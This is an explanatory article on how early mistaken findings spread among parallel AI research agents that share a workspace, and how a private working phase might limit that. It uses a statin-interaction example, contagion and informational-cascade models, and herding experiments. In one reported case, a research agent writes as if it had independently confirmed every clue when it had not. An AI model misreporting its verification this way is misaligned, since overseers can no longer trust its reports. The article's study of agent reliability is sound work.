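# How parallel AI research agents mislead one another with early findings, and how working in private first can limit it

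## Parallel research agents and the shared workspace

A research agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, that works in a loop. It calls a tool such as a literature search or a calculator, reads the result, and chooses its next step, until it can answer the question. Developers often run several agents on the same question at once, because a single run can go wrong early and never recover. Each of these parallel agents, called a solver, works on the whole question and can give a complete answer by itself.

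Some systems also let the solvers share intermediate findings. These are anything a solver records before its final answer, such as a fact, a tool result, a failed approach or a hunch. Sharing keeps solvers from repeating each other's work, but it also means that one wrong finding can affect every solver's reasoning.

### What an agent does in one round

Suppose someone gives a research agent this invented case. A patient who has taken fluvastatin, a cholesterol drug, for years develops muscle damage two weeks after starting fluconazole, an antifungal. Which liver enzyme did the fluconazole block? The right answer is CYP2C9, the enzyme that breaks down most of the fluvastatin. CYP3A4 is the tempting wrong answer because it breaks down several better-known statins and appears in many warnings about combining statins with antifungals.

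The agent works in rounds. *BioMedArena* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a toolkit for building and testing biomedical research agents, describes a loop typical of such systems. At the start of each round, a surrounding program sends the model a list of tools and the full record so far (the question, the model's earlier reasoning and the results of earlier tool calls). The model replies with text, which may include requests to use those tools. The program runs the requests, in parallel where they do not depend on each other, and adds the results to the record for the next round.

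Mistakes carry over in the same way. If the agent misreads a paper in round 2, the misreading stays in the record and later searches build on it. This is the main argument for running several solvers and comparing their results.

The comparison is useful only if copies of one model can behave differently, and they usually do because the program picks the model's words partly at random. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the program draws one. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. Before drawing, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

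Suppose the model is writing a search query about the patient, and the next word is "statins" with probability 0.6, "fluvastatin" with probability 0.3 and "antifungals" with probability 0.1. At τ = 1, the program samples with those probabilities. At τ = 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at τ = 0.1 the program picks "statins" about 99.9 percent of the time. A solver that draws "fluvastatin" gets back different papers from one that draws "statins", and those papers enter its record and change its next query. After a few rounds, two copies of the same model can be following quite different lines of inquiry.

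Wu and colleagues give each of their solvers a different temperature, spaced evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, to keep the runs from being too similar. However, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, according to OpenRouter (2026), a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Solvers built on that model have to rely for variety on the provider's default randomness or on something else, such as different instructions.

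### Voting among isolated solvers

The simplest way to use several solvers is to let them work without any contact and take the most common final answer. This method is called self-consistency. With N solvers, and aᵢ as the answer of solver i, the system outputs

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if solver i gave answer a and 0 if it did not.

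Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method for reasoning without tools. They drew 40 separate solutions to each problem from Google's PaLM-540B at a temperature of 0.7. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy rose from 56.5 percent with a single solution to 74.4 percent with the vote. They suggest that many sound lines of reasoning may lead to the right answer, while faulty ones tend to lead to different wrong answers.

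A vote can therefore succeed even when most runs fail. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a model that is right only 30 percent of the time. If the other 70 percent is split evenly among seven wrong answers, the right answer still leads, and adding runs makes it more likely to win. The textbook also states that accuracy always improves with more runs, but this isn't true of every question. Self-consistency relies on errors being spread across different answers, and some questions have one tempting wrong answer. If the whole 70 percent falls on that answer, a single run is right 30 percent of the time, but a majority of five is right only about 16 percent of the time, and larger groups do even worse.

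The fluvastatin question is of this kind. Four solvers take it on in isolation:

- Solver A searches for interactions between statins and antifungals, finds a review that discusses CYP3A4 at length, and answers CYP3A4.
- Solver B opens the prescribing information for simvastatin, a related drug, and reaches the same answer.
- Solver C looks up how the body breaks down fluvastatin in particular, finds CYP2C9, confirms that fluconazole blocks that enzyme, and answers CYP2C9.
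- Solver D spends eight rounds on the possibility of an inherited muscle disease, rules it out, and then guesses CYP3A4.

CYP3A4 wins by three votes to one. Wu and colleagues name two weaknesses of self-consistency, and both affect this vote. First, the runs are isolated from one another, so A, B and D never see C's page on fluvastatin, which might have changed all three answers. Second, the vote counts only final answers, so D's guess counts as much as C's evidence, and C is outvoted even though it was the only solver that did the right check.

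The measured gain from self-consistency can be modest for agents with tools. Wu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HLE-Gold, a set of 149 expert-level biology and chemistry questions, and BixBench, a set of 205 computational biology questions. A single agent scored 32.2 percent on HLE-Gold and 34.1 percent on BixBench. Self-consistency scored 35.6 percent on both, a gain of five correct answers on HLE-Gold and three on BixBench.

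### Sharing findings during the search

A shared workspace, where solvers post intermediate findings and read each other's, seems to remedy both weaknesses. Suppose that in round 3 solver C posts "CYP2C9 breaks down most fluvastatin", with the page it came from. A and B read this and see that they were looking at the wrong statins. D posts that the patient shows no sign of an inherited muscle disease, so no other solver spends rounds checking for one. All four solvers answer CYP2C9, and C no longer has to win a vote against three solvers that never saw its evidence.

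Suppose instead that in round 1, before C has looked anything up, A posts "Statins and antifungals of this type interact through CYP3A4." This is true of several statins but not of fluvastatin, the one this patient takes. C reads the post and, instead of looking up fluvastatin, searches for evidence that fluconazole blocks CYP3A4. It does so moderately, so C finds a true statement that seems to support A and posts it too. B and D then see two entries that agree, and the vote is four to zero for CYP3A4. To anyone who sees only the tally, this looks more reliable than the earlier three to one, but all four votes trace back to one review that A read too broadly.

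Early findings can mislead other solvers because a solver reading the workspace cannot easily tell a confident guess from a checked fact. Language models tend to write both in much the same assured style, and the search results that would show the difference stay in the record of the solver that ran the search. A reader could repeat the check, but if every solver repeats every check, sharing saves no work.

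Wu and colleagues describe the danger similarly. They say that with indiscriminate sharing, "confident guesses become indistinguishable from verified facts", and an early speculative claim pulls the other solvers toward it before alternatives emerge. They did not measure this explanation directly, but their results are compatible with it. When their four solvers could share from the start, accuracy was 32.9 percent on HLE-Gold and 32.2 percent on BixBench, slightly below self-consistency on both. This is weak evidence at most, because the gaps are only four and seven questions and the sharing version also counted votes differently.

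An older result hints that models are poor judges of such things. Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the probability PaLM-540B gave to the solution behind it. Accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1 percent, about the same as with unweighted votes, because the model rated its right and wrong solutions as almost equally likely. PaLM is a 2022 model and was scoring its own work, so the result is weak evidence of how well current models judge notes written by others.

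### Four ways to arrange the agents

Isolated solvers and a shared workspace are two of four common ways to arrange agents. The arrangement determines what agents pass to one another and how early. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares the four mainly by how much time each wastes.

**Isolated solvers** share nothing until the end, as in self-consistency. No solver waits for another or picks up another's wrong findings, but each has to rediscover the same facts and dead ends.

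In **debate**, agents exchange finished answers. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested a version in which copies of one model first answer separately, then read each other's answers and reasoning and revise their own. The tests usually used three agents and two rounds. On arithmetic problems, a single ChatGPT-based agent got 67 percent right, a majority vote 69 percent, and debate about 82 percent. Debate used more model calls than the vote, so some of that gain may come from the extra computation.

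Du and colleagues observed that the agents were "relatively 'agreeable'", and that prompts that made them keep their own solutions longer led to better final answers. Debate at least guarantees that every agent works out an answer before seeing the others'. But in each round, every agent must wait for the slowest one and read a message from each of the others. With N agents, that makes N(N − 1) messages to read per round, or 12 for four agents and 56 for eight.

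**A manager with subordinate agents** assigns each of them part of the task, waits for the results and combines them. The subordinates usually work on pieces of the question, so they are not solvers in the sense used above, and they learn of one another's findings only if the manager passes them on. That limits the direct spread of errors, but the manager can lose details when it summarizes, and correcting a mistake it has already sent out takes another round of delegation. This arrangement can also be slow. In one programming task that Mao and colleagues examined, the main agent of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, spent 73 percent of its time waiting for its subordinates.

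**Peers with a shared workspace** have no manager between them. They post findings while still working, and others can build on an entry as soon as they read it. Of the four arrangements, only this one shows every agent unfinished work directly. Mao and colleagues favor it and built a programming system, DELM, on it, but they too note that a defect in one shared result can spread to several agents' solutions.

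*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Sakana AI in which a central controller manages parallel workers that run machine-learning experiments. Each worker starts a research cycle by loading a shared memory and the other workers' conclusions, and ends it by publishing its own conclusions. The system can also archive and clear the accumulated histories and memory at intervals to keep old material from biasing later cycles.

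### Early history

The shared workspace is much older than self-consistency (2022) and multi-agent debate (2023). *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986) traces it to Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition system that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed between 1971 and 1976. In Hearsay-II, separate programs specialized in tasks such as recognizing words or parsing phrases, and communicated by writing hypotheses to a common database called the blackboard. Every hypothesis carried a credibility rating (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, 1980). Blackboard systems also had a separate control component that decided which program should act next. *Blackboard Systems* (Corkill, 1991) treats this component as essential to the design. The free-text workspace in the fluvastatin example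 has no credibility ratings and no control component.

Even with credibility ratings, early errors could spread. *The Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed* (Lesser and Corkill, 1983) describes experiments in which three copies of Hearsay-II each received a different segment of a speech recording and exchanged partial interpretations. The network performed well overall, but a copy with noisy data often produced an inaccurate interpretation quickly and sent it to the copies with better data. This distracted them and significantly delayed the accurate solutions.

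## How a wrong early finding spreads from agent to agent

A wrong post in a shared workspace does harm only when other solvers rely on it. In the fluvastatin case, solver A's early post about CYP3A4 led all four solvers to the wrong enzyme. Several steps came between that post and the final vote, and researchers have studied most of them separately.

### The path of one claim

Solver A finds a sound review, which says that many statins interact with this group of antifungals through CYP3A4. A's post leaves out the word "many", which was the only sign that fluvastatin might be an exception.

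Some software that stores notes for agents makes the same kind of change. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two products, mem0 and LangMem, that condense conversations into short facts for agents to use later. In one test, an early remark in the conversation said that an employee was an administrator, but nothing in it mentioned that she had since lost that role. Both products stored the old role as a plain fact, and an agent relying on the stored note wrongly approved 11 of 16 access requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. Agents also overstate things in notes they write themselves. *Beyond Memory* (2026), which describes a wiki that people maintain with agents' help, reports that agents filed projections as if they were measured facts, and that later readers could not tell them apart.

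Next, solver C reads A's post. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between repeating a false claim and adopting it. An agent has adopted a claim if its output logically implies the claim, or if its conclusion or action depends on the claim. If C writes "A suggests CYP3A4, but I have not checked fluvastatin", it has only repeated the claim. But if C searches for "fluconazole CYP3A4 inhibition", it has adopted the claim, even if it never says the claim is true, because that search makes sense only if CYP3A4 is the enzyme that matters.

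The wording of a post affects whether readers rely on it. Kwon gave five models the same false statement about Alice in different wordings. When the statement was unqualified, every model wrongly granted 81 percent of requests. When it included the word "probably", two Claude models granted none, and the other three granted between 24 and 40 percent. Attributing the unqualified statement to an ordinary user made a large difference for only one model. If solvers behave similarly, A's omission of "many" may do more damage than omitting a citation would.

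After its search, C posts "Fluconazole inhibits CYP3A4, which explains the muscle damage." The first half comes from C's own search and the second from A, but the post does not mention A, so to B and D it looks like the result of a separate investigation. A also reads the post, takes it as confirmation of its own claim, and stops looking.

In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a similar real run. The task was to identify an essay from clues about its author, including that the author had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad. The main agent asked a second agent to find the author, which reported that the historian Alexis Peri matched. The record contains no searches supporting this report, and several of the talks were not clearly about the siege. The main agent accepted the report and wrote as if it had confirmed every clue independently.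 The final answer was correct, so anyone checking only final answers would have missed the problem.

A reader with no other source has little chance of catching a false claim in a shared store of findings. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, had six agents share a store for six rounds, then asked a separate reader questions that it had to answer from the store alone. When the store held a false claim and nothing that contradicted it, the reader repeated the claim 97 to 99 percent of the time. This is close to a worst case, because the scenarios were fictional and the reader could not look anything up. A research agent can check claims against other sources, but it may not do so.

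### Where errors begin in research runs

The danger of sharing early depends on how often early findings are wrong. Wang, Feng and colleagues collected 2,790 runs in which two agent systems, each run separately with three models, attempted 465 research tasks. They divided every run into spans, stretches of work with a single aim, such as finding a source or comparing candidates. Language models proposed which spans contained errors, and human experts checked the proposals. A span counted as an error only if it introduced or relied on a mistaken or unsupported claim that affected the path to the answer. Failed searches and tentative guesses did not count.

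By this measure, 97.3 percent of failed runs and 36.9 percent of successful runs contained at least one error. Since 67.7 percent of all runs contained an error, these figures imply that about half of all runs failed, including about 73 percent of those with an error and about 4 percent of those without one. The method probably exaggerates this gap, because the experts could see the correct answer while labeling and were looking for errors that affected the result. Still, agents in more than a third of the successful runs would have had an error to post.

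In failed runs, first errors were especially common near the start and near the end. One early error came in a question about a snooker match. The clues included the players' scores, the year the loser turned professional and the referee's career. In the first span, the agent picked the 2021 UK Championship final as a likely candidate before checking most of the clues. It then looked up that final and its referee. Eventually it used the year the winner turned professional to satisfy the clue about the loser, and it never reconsidered its choice of match. If other solvers had been reading a shared workspace, they could have seen this match proposed as a strong candidate almost immediately.

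The error rate depended on the kind of work as well as the timing. Errors appeared in 2.9 percent of the spans in which the agent searched, 60.5 percent of those in which it chose between candidates, and 51.8 percent of those in which it wrote its final answer. Some of this difference comes from the definition of an error, which requires the agent to have committed to a claim. Still, the difference suggests that a search result posted in round 2 may be safer to share than a verdict posted in round 8.

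*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, the median error entered 18 percent of the way through. A language model labeled the errors under instructions to find the earliest fault that led to the failure, which favors early positions. If the figure is roughly right, about half of these errors would occur during a private phase lasting the first fifth of a run, but a solver that has not noticed its mistake could still post it to the shared workspace as soon as sharing begins.

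In 72 percent of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88 percent of those runs, no agent acted on it.

### A contagion model

Xie and colleagues model the spread of a false claim in much the same way that epidemiologists model the spread of a disease. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that solver i has adopted the claim at round t. In the next round, this probability is

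$$s_i(t+1) = (1-d)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-b\,a_{ij}\,s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here aᵢⱼ is 1 if solver i reads solver j and 0 otherwise. The adoption probability b is the chance that reading one mistaken solver leads the reader to adopt the claim in that round. The recovery rate d is the chance that a solver that has adopted the claim drops it for any reason.

The first part of the equation covers solvers that have already adopted the claim and keep it, and the second covers those that have not adopted it yet. The product is the chance that a solver in the second group resists every colleague it reads. If b is 0.37 and a solver reads three mistaken colleagues, it resists all of them with probability 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63, or about 0.25, so it adopts the claim with probability of about 0.75.

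When few solvers have adopted the claim, the equation is approximately

$$\mathbf{s}(t+1) \approx \bigl[(1-d)I + bA\bigr]\,\mathbf{s}(t)$$

where A is the table of all the aᵢⱼ values and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. Over repeated rounds, the number of adopters then grows by a factor of about 1 − d + b × ρ(A) per round. This factor is greater than 1, so that the claim spreads, when

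$$b \times \rho(A) > d$$

The spectral radius of A, written ρ(A), is the size of the matrix's largest eigenvalue. It is roughly the number of readers each adopter reaches per round, averaged over many rounds. If four solvers all read one another, each adopter reaches three others, so ρ(A) is 3. If a central agent exchanges messages with four others that do not read each other, the claim reaches four agents when it leaves the center and only one when it returns. In that case, ρ(A) is the geometric mean of 4 and 1, which is 2. In a one-way chain, each agent reaches only the next and the last reaches nobody, so the claim runs out of new readers and ρ(A) is 0.

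To estimate b and d, Xie and colleagues ran groups of five agents for five rounds, with 20 trials for each arrangement. They gave one agent a random codeword and counted how many agents included it in their output in each round.

| Who reads whom | ρ(A) | Fitted b | Fitted d | Final share with the codeword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links in both directions | depends on the links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
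| Center and four others | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The model reproduced these curves closely, but the growth condition describes only whether a claim can keep spreading indefinitely. In the short chain, b × ρ(A) is 0, yet the codeword reached almost everyone because it needed to move only a few steps to reach the end.

The low b in the last row does not mean those agents were hard to influence, because each could read four others every round. If all four had the codeword, the model predicts an 84 percent chance that the fifth agent would pick it up, not far below the 92 percent for a single exposure in the chain. The equation treats every exposure as a separate chance to adopt the claim. Agents may instead gain little from seeing the same claim four times, which would lower the fitted b.

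A codeword also has no meaning, so an agent cannot use it as a premise. These values therefore measure how readily agents repeat something, which is weaker than adoption as Xie and colleagues define it.

Even so, the last row is useful for an illustration, because its arrangement resembles a workspace that every solver reads. Suppose four solvers read one another every round, and A alone has adopted the CYP3A4 claim. The share of adopters is 25 percent. With b = 0.37 and d = 0.025, A keeps the claim with probability 0.975, and each of the others adopts it with probability 0.37. The expected share after one round is

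$$\frac{0.975 + 3 \times 0.37}{4} \approx 0.52$$

After a second round, an average of about 76 percent of the solvers hold the claim across many imagined runs. The growth slows because fewer solvers are left to persuade. In about a quarter of the runs, none of the other three solvers adopts the claim in the first round.

Xie and colleagues also fitted the model to runs with planted false claims, which are closer to the case here, although the fit was looser. When every agent read all the others, b was between 0.26 and 0.36. In one set of these runs with four agents, b was 0.26 and d was 0.10. With those values, A's mistake spreads more slowly in the example, but the expected share still rises from 25 percent to 42 percent after one round and 57 percent after two.

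How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In two systems built around a central agent, an error planted with that agent reached every agent. An error planted with one of the others reached an average of 10 percent of agents in one system and 16 percent in the other. In a workspace that everyone reads, every solver can reach all the others directly, as the central agent does, so an error that starts with any solver is more dangerous than one that starts with a non-central agent in those two systems.

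The model tracks one false claim and leaves out true findings that compete with it, such as C's finding that CYP2C9 breaks down fluvastatin. Such findings are important in research, but the model can represent any correction from them only as a higher d. It also gives every solver the same b, whatever that solver already knows.

### Interrupting the spread by tracing claims

Xie and colleagues then built a program that sits between the agents and inspects each message before delivering it. It splits the message into single claims and compares each one with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the record, and it returns claims that contradict the record to the agent that wrote them, with the conflicting evidence. The remaining claims are uncertain. The program's lightest setting forwards them with a warning, the middle one checks those from influential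 agents, and the strictest checks them all.

Across three systems and several kinds of planted error, the final output was free of the error in an average of 89 percent of runs on the lightest setting, 93 percent on the middle one and 94 percent on the strictest. When the agents instead reviewed their own messages before sending them, the average was 32 percent. In the four-agent system where b had been 0.26, the lightest setting reduced b to 0.05, and the final share of agents with the error fell from 76 to 17 percent.

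The program had to be able to stop messages to be effective. When it could check claims but not block them or send them back, only 3 percent of runs ended without the error, about the same as with no protection. The strictest checking setting used about 57,600 tokens for each usable, error-free result, compared with about 12,700 when agents reviewed their own messages.

These results show that lowering b can contain an error, but the test favored the program, which checked uncertain claims using a knowledge base the researchers had built. Solvers working on an open research question usually have no such reference.

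### What a private phase could change

A private phase keeps the solvers from reading one another for the first T rounds, without anyone inspecting the messages. Every entry in A is 0 during those rounds. Once sharing begins, all four solvers read one another and ρ(A) is 3, the same as without a private phase, because it depends only on who reads whom. The private phase can still affect what the solvers post first and how they respond to what they read.

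Suppose, using invented figures, that each of four solvers has a 30 percent chance of being wrong in its first post if it writes in round 1, and a 10 percent chance if it has several rounds to check first. If the solvers make mistakes independently, the extra rounds reduce the chance that at least one first post is wrong from 76 percent to 34 percent. Whether extra rounds help in practice depends on how the solvers use them. The study of error spans found far more errors in decisions than in searches, so a solver that uses its private rounds to reach a hasty verdict could write a worse first post than one that immediately shares its search results.

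The private phase could also lower b, because a solver that has already looked up fluvastatin has a reason to doubt A's post. Research on the memory of single agents supports this indirectly. *MemDoctor* (2026) found that distorting a stored record raised the rate of wrong answers by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 points when other records or saved images supported the right answer. In Kwon's experiments with Alice, three models that could also consult a reliable staff directory made no wrong approvals.

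If b fell by the same proportion as in *MemDoctor*, it would go from 0.37 to about 0.05. The expected share of adopters in the four-solver example would then rise from 25 percent to 28 and then 31 percent, instead of to 52 and then 76 percent. The claim would still spread, because 0.05 × 3 is greater than 0.025, and b would have to fall below about 0.008 to stop the growth. But research runs have a limited number of rounds, so slowing an error may be enough to keep it from determining the answer.

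The benefit may be smaller in practice. The solvers' own evidence may be poor, whereas Kwon's directory was always right. Solvers may also ignore good evidence, as agents did in most of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined. And a solver that trusts its own work more will resist true posts as well as false ones. If A has spent five rounds building a case for CYP3A4, C's correct post about CYP2C9 may sway A less than it would have in round 1.

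On the fluvastatin question, three of the four solvers wrongly answered CYP3A4 when they worked alone, so a private phase would not prevent the error. When sharing began, C would face three mistaken solvers instead of one. Its chance of adopting their answer after a single round would be 75 percent if b were 0.37 and 14 percent if b were 0.05. When a question has one tempting wrong answer, the outcome therefore depends largely on whether C's own evidence makes it harder to persuade and whether C can persuade the others.

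### When errors shrink instead

Errors do not always spread when agents read one another's work. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had agents write about ten topics, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. The first agent answered a prompt, and each later agent received the prompt with all earlier answers and wrote an updated version. The researchers split every answer into single claims and used reference facts and a language model's judgment to score how poorly supported the claims were, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

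In 250 chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. In 250 chains of two agents, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The later agent corrected 35 percent of them and weakened 19 percent, while 21 percent remained errors and 7 percent became worse.

Some of this improvement came from the later agent deleting 11 percent of the claims. In another 4 percent, it spoiled or needlessly removed true information. A separate measure of factual accuracy fell slightly along the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769.

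Part of the improvement also came from the choice of models. The averages by model match the averages by position exactly, which means that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main runs and LLaMA-3-70B always went last in the chains of three. A lower score at the end could therefore reflect a difference between the models. Jamshidi and colleagues also tried other orders, which helps to separate the effect of position from the effect of the model. When GPT-5.3 went last, it scored 0.326 or 0.338, compared with about 0.42 when it went first. So the same model did better when it had earlier answers to work from, but its score fell by less than in the main result.

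The shape of the network does not explain the contrast with *From Spark to Fire*. Agents passed their work in one direction in the *Hallucination Cascade* experiments and in some of the systems that Xie and colleagues tested. In one experiment, Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a data source that had moved. The notice reached every agent in five of the six systems, including one chain, and 89 percent of the agents in the sixth, also a chain. Some of these systems had an agent assigned to review the others' work.

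The tasks were different, however. Jamshidi and colleagues gave each agent a complete answer and asked for a better one, so finding faults in the text was part of the job. The topics were also well covered in language models' training, so a later agent could recognize an earlier agent's mistake. The notice about the data source, by contrast, was plausible, and nothing in the agents' training would have shown that it was out of date. The agents had other work to do, and the notice appeared to be information they needed for it.

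The two studies also measured different things. Xie and colleagues followed one false claim and counted the agents that used it. Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over all the claims in an answer, and that average can improve even if one damaging claim survives. Their design included runs with planted errors, but they don't report separate results for those runs, which would have allowed a more direct comparison.

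Solvers with a shared workspace fall between these two. They can search for evidence, so they are better able to catch a mistake than agents that have only a planted notice. But they read the workspace to help their own search, and nobody has asked them to improve the posts there. C would have good reason to look up fluvastatin if its task were to review A's post, but its task is to answer the question, so the post looks like a step that someone else has already done.

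## How reading one another's work narrows the search

A shared workspace can do harm even when every post in it is true. Suppose solver A correctly posts that many statins interact with antifungals through CYP3A4. Solvers B, C and D each judge this the most promising lead and spend their next rounds on it, so nobody looks up fluvastatin or checks for an inherited muscle disease. The system runs four solvers but searches little more than one would alone. A final vote also helps less, because the solvers are more likely to agree on the same wrong answer.

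### Why ignoring one's own evidence can be rational

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed how careful people can all make the same wrong choice by following others. Abhijit Banerjee independently reached a similar result the same year. An informational cascade begins when the choices a person has seen outweigh their own information, whatever it is, so their best decision is to follow the others.

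In the simplest version, people choose one at a time between two options that seem equally likely to be right. Each person has a private clue that points to the right option with probability p. Everyone sees the earlier choices but not the clues behind them, and anyone whose information favors neither option flips a coin.

Suppose four solvers choose between CYP2C9 and CYP3A4 in this way, and each solver's clue is right 70 percent of the time.

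- A's clue points to CYP3A4, so A chooses CYP3A4.
- B also chooses CYP3A4. Either B's clue agreed with A's choice, or it pointed to CYP2C9, which left B undecided, and the coin came up for CYP3A4.
- C's clue points to CYP2C9. C has to weigh it against the two choices it has seen.

If CYP3A4 is right, B had an 85 percent chance of choosing it (70 percent from a correct clue, plus half of the remaining 30 percent from the coin). If CYP3A4 is wrong, that chance was 65 percent. C can therefore work out the probability that CYP3A4 is right:

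$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.85 \times 0.3}{0.7 \times 0.85 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.65 \times 0.7} \approx 0.57$$

The numerator multiplies the chances of A's choice, B's choice and C's clue if CYP3A4 is right. The second product in the denominator multiplies the chances of the same three events if it is wrong. Since 57 percent is more than half, C should choose CYP3A4 against its own clue. D knows that C would have chosen CYP3A4 with either clue, so D learns nothing from C's choice and faces the same decision that C did. D therefore also chooses CYP3A4 whatever its own clue, and so would every later solver.

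Cascades start quickly. When p is 0.7, one has begun in 79 percent of cases once two people have chosen, and in 96 percent once four have. The probability that the group eventually settles on the right option is

$$\frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

which is about 75 percent in this example. That is hardly better than the 70 percent that each person could manage alone. If people could see one another's clues instead, a majority of 25 clues would be right about 98 percent of the time.

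Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a group may do better if the first several people's choices stay hidden until all of them have chosen. In their example, hiding the first five choices raises the eventual accuracy of later people from 75 to about 86 percent. The first five get no help from one another, but their choices give everyone else five separate pieces of evidence. A private phase for research agents relies on much the same idea.

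A well-informed first person can make matters worse. If A's clue were right 71 percent of the time and everyone else's 70 percent, B would always follow A, and so would everyone after B. The group would then be right 71 percent of the time. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) notes that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from least to most senior to guard against this. A team that combines one strong model with several weaker ones may have a similar reason to hold back the strong model's first opinion.

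Banerjee's model, which the same survey summarizes, is closer to an open research question because it has infinitely many possible answers. The right answer is some number between 0 and 1. Some people get no clue about it, and the others get a clue that is either exactly right or worthless, but they don't know which. People gain only by matching the right answer exactly, so they copy an earlier answer exactly or not at all, and they can still settle on a wrong one.

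### Where language models depart from the theory

Solvers can post evidence as well as conclusions. In the theory, a wrong cascade cannot last forever if everyone sees the clues, because enough contrary clues eventually change people's choices. A workspace full of search results should therefore be safer than one full of conclusions. But a post may leave out the evidence behind it, as A's did when it dropped the word "many".

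The theory also assumes that clues are independent, given the right answer. Copies of one model share their training and often use the same search engine, so they may all find the same misleading review. Neither sharing every clue nor taking a vote would correct that error.

Following is also more harmful for research agents than for people in the theory, who receive their clues whatever they choose. A solver gets its evidence by deciding where to look, so if C follows A's lead, it may never open the page on fluvastatin and find the contrary clue. But solvers act many times and can change course, whereas people in the simple model choose once.

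Finally, language models may not weigh other agents' choices as the theory's rational people do. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) told a small model, Mistral 7B, how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, then asked whether it would share the post too. The model shared at most 1 percent of the time when 2 of 10 accounts had shared, but between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. Both groups had the same 20 percent share rate, and if the other accounts had all declined to share, the group of 100 would be stronger evidence against sharing. But the researchers also told the model to maximize engagement, so its answers may not show how it would weigh evidence when looking for the truth.

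### Choosing songs with and without popularity counts

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large groups of agents form cascades. It adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs, sometimes seeing how many times each had already been downloaded. The new version used 48 AI-generated songs, with titles and lyrics but no sound. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics, and could then recommend any of those four songs, but no others.

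Hashemi and colleagues ran the experiment with 13 models, each in 17 separate "worlds". In the independent world, 1,440 agents chose without any information about the others. In eight weak-influence worlds, 720 agents took turns and saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, with the titles in random order. Eight strong-influence worlds were the same, except that the most recommended songs came first.

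To measure herding, the researchers compared each song's share of all recommendations with its share in the independent world. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where pᵢ is song i's share in an influence world and qᵢ its share in the independent world. The result is 0 if the shares match. If two songs were equally popular in the independent world, a split of 80 to 20 would give 0.19, and a split of 90 to 10 would give 0.37.

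On average, the models moved about nine times as far from their independent choices as people did under weak influence, and about four times as far under strong influence. These ratios are rough because people in Music Lab listened to different songs and downloaded them instead of recommending them.

Early choices had a lasting effect. The table gives correlations between songs' shares, where 1 is a perfect match. The "Independent" columns compare the influence worlds with the independent world, and the "First 30" columns compare the first 30 agents in each influence world with all later agents. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer.

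| Who chose | Independent, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Independent, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Music Lab | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Five reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Eight other models, average | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

Later agents' choices would partly match those of the first 30 even without any influence, since agents built on one model tend to like the same songs, so the gap between the columns is better evidence of influence. Under strong influence, the first 30 agents predicted later choices better than the independent world did for all 13 models. The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, with correlations of 0.998 and 0.118. Its later agents almost exactly reproduced whatever ranking the first 30 produced.

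People's choices also recovered, while the models' mostly did not. In 15 of the 16 Music Lab influence worlds, the ranking was closer to the independent ranking in the second half of the experiment than in the first. The models' rankings shifted in different directions, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. A longer experiment might have shown more recovery.

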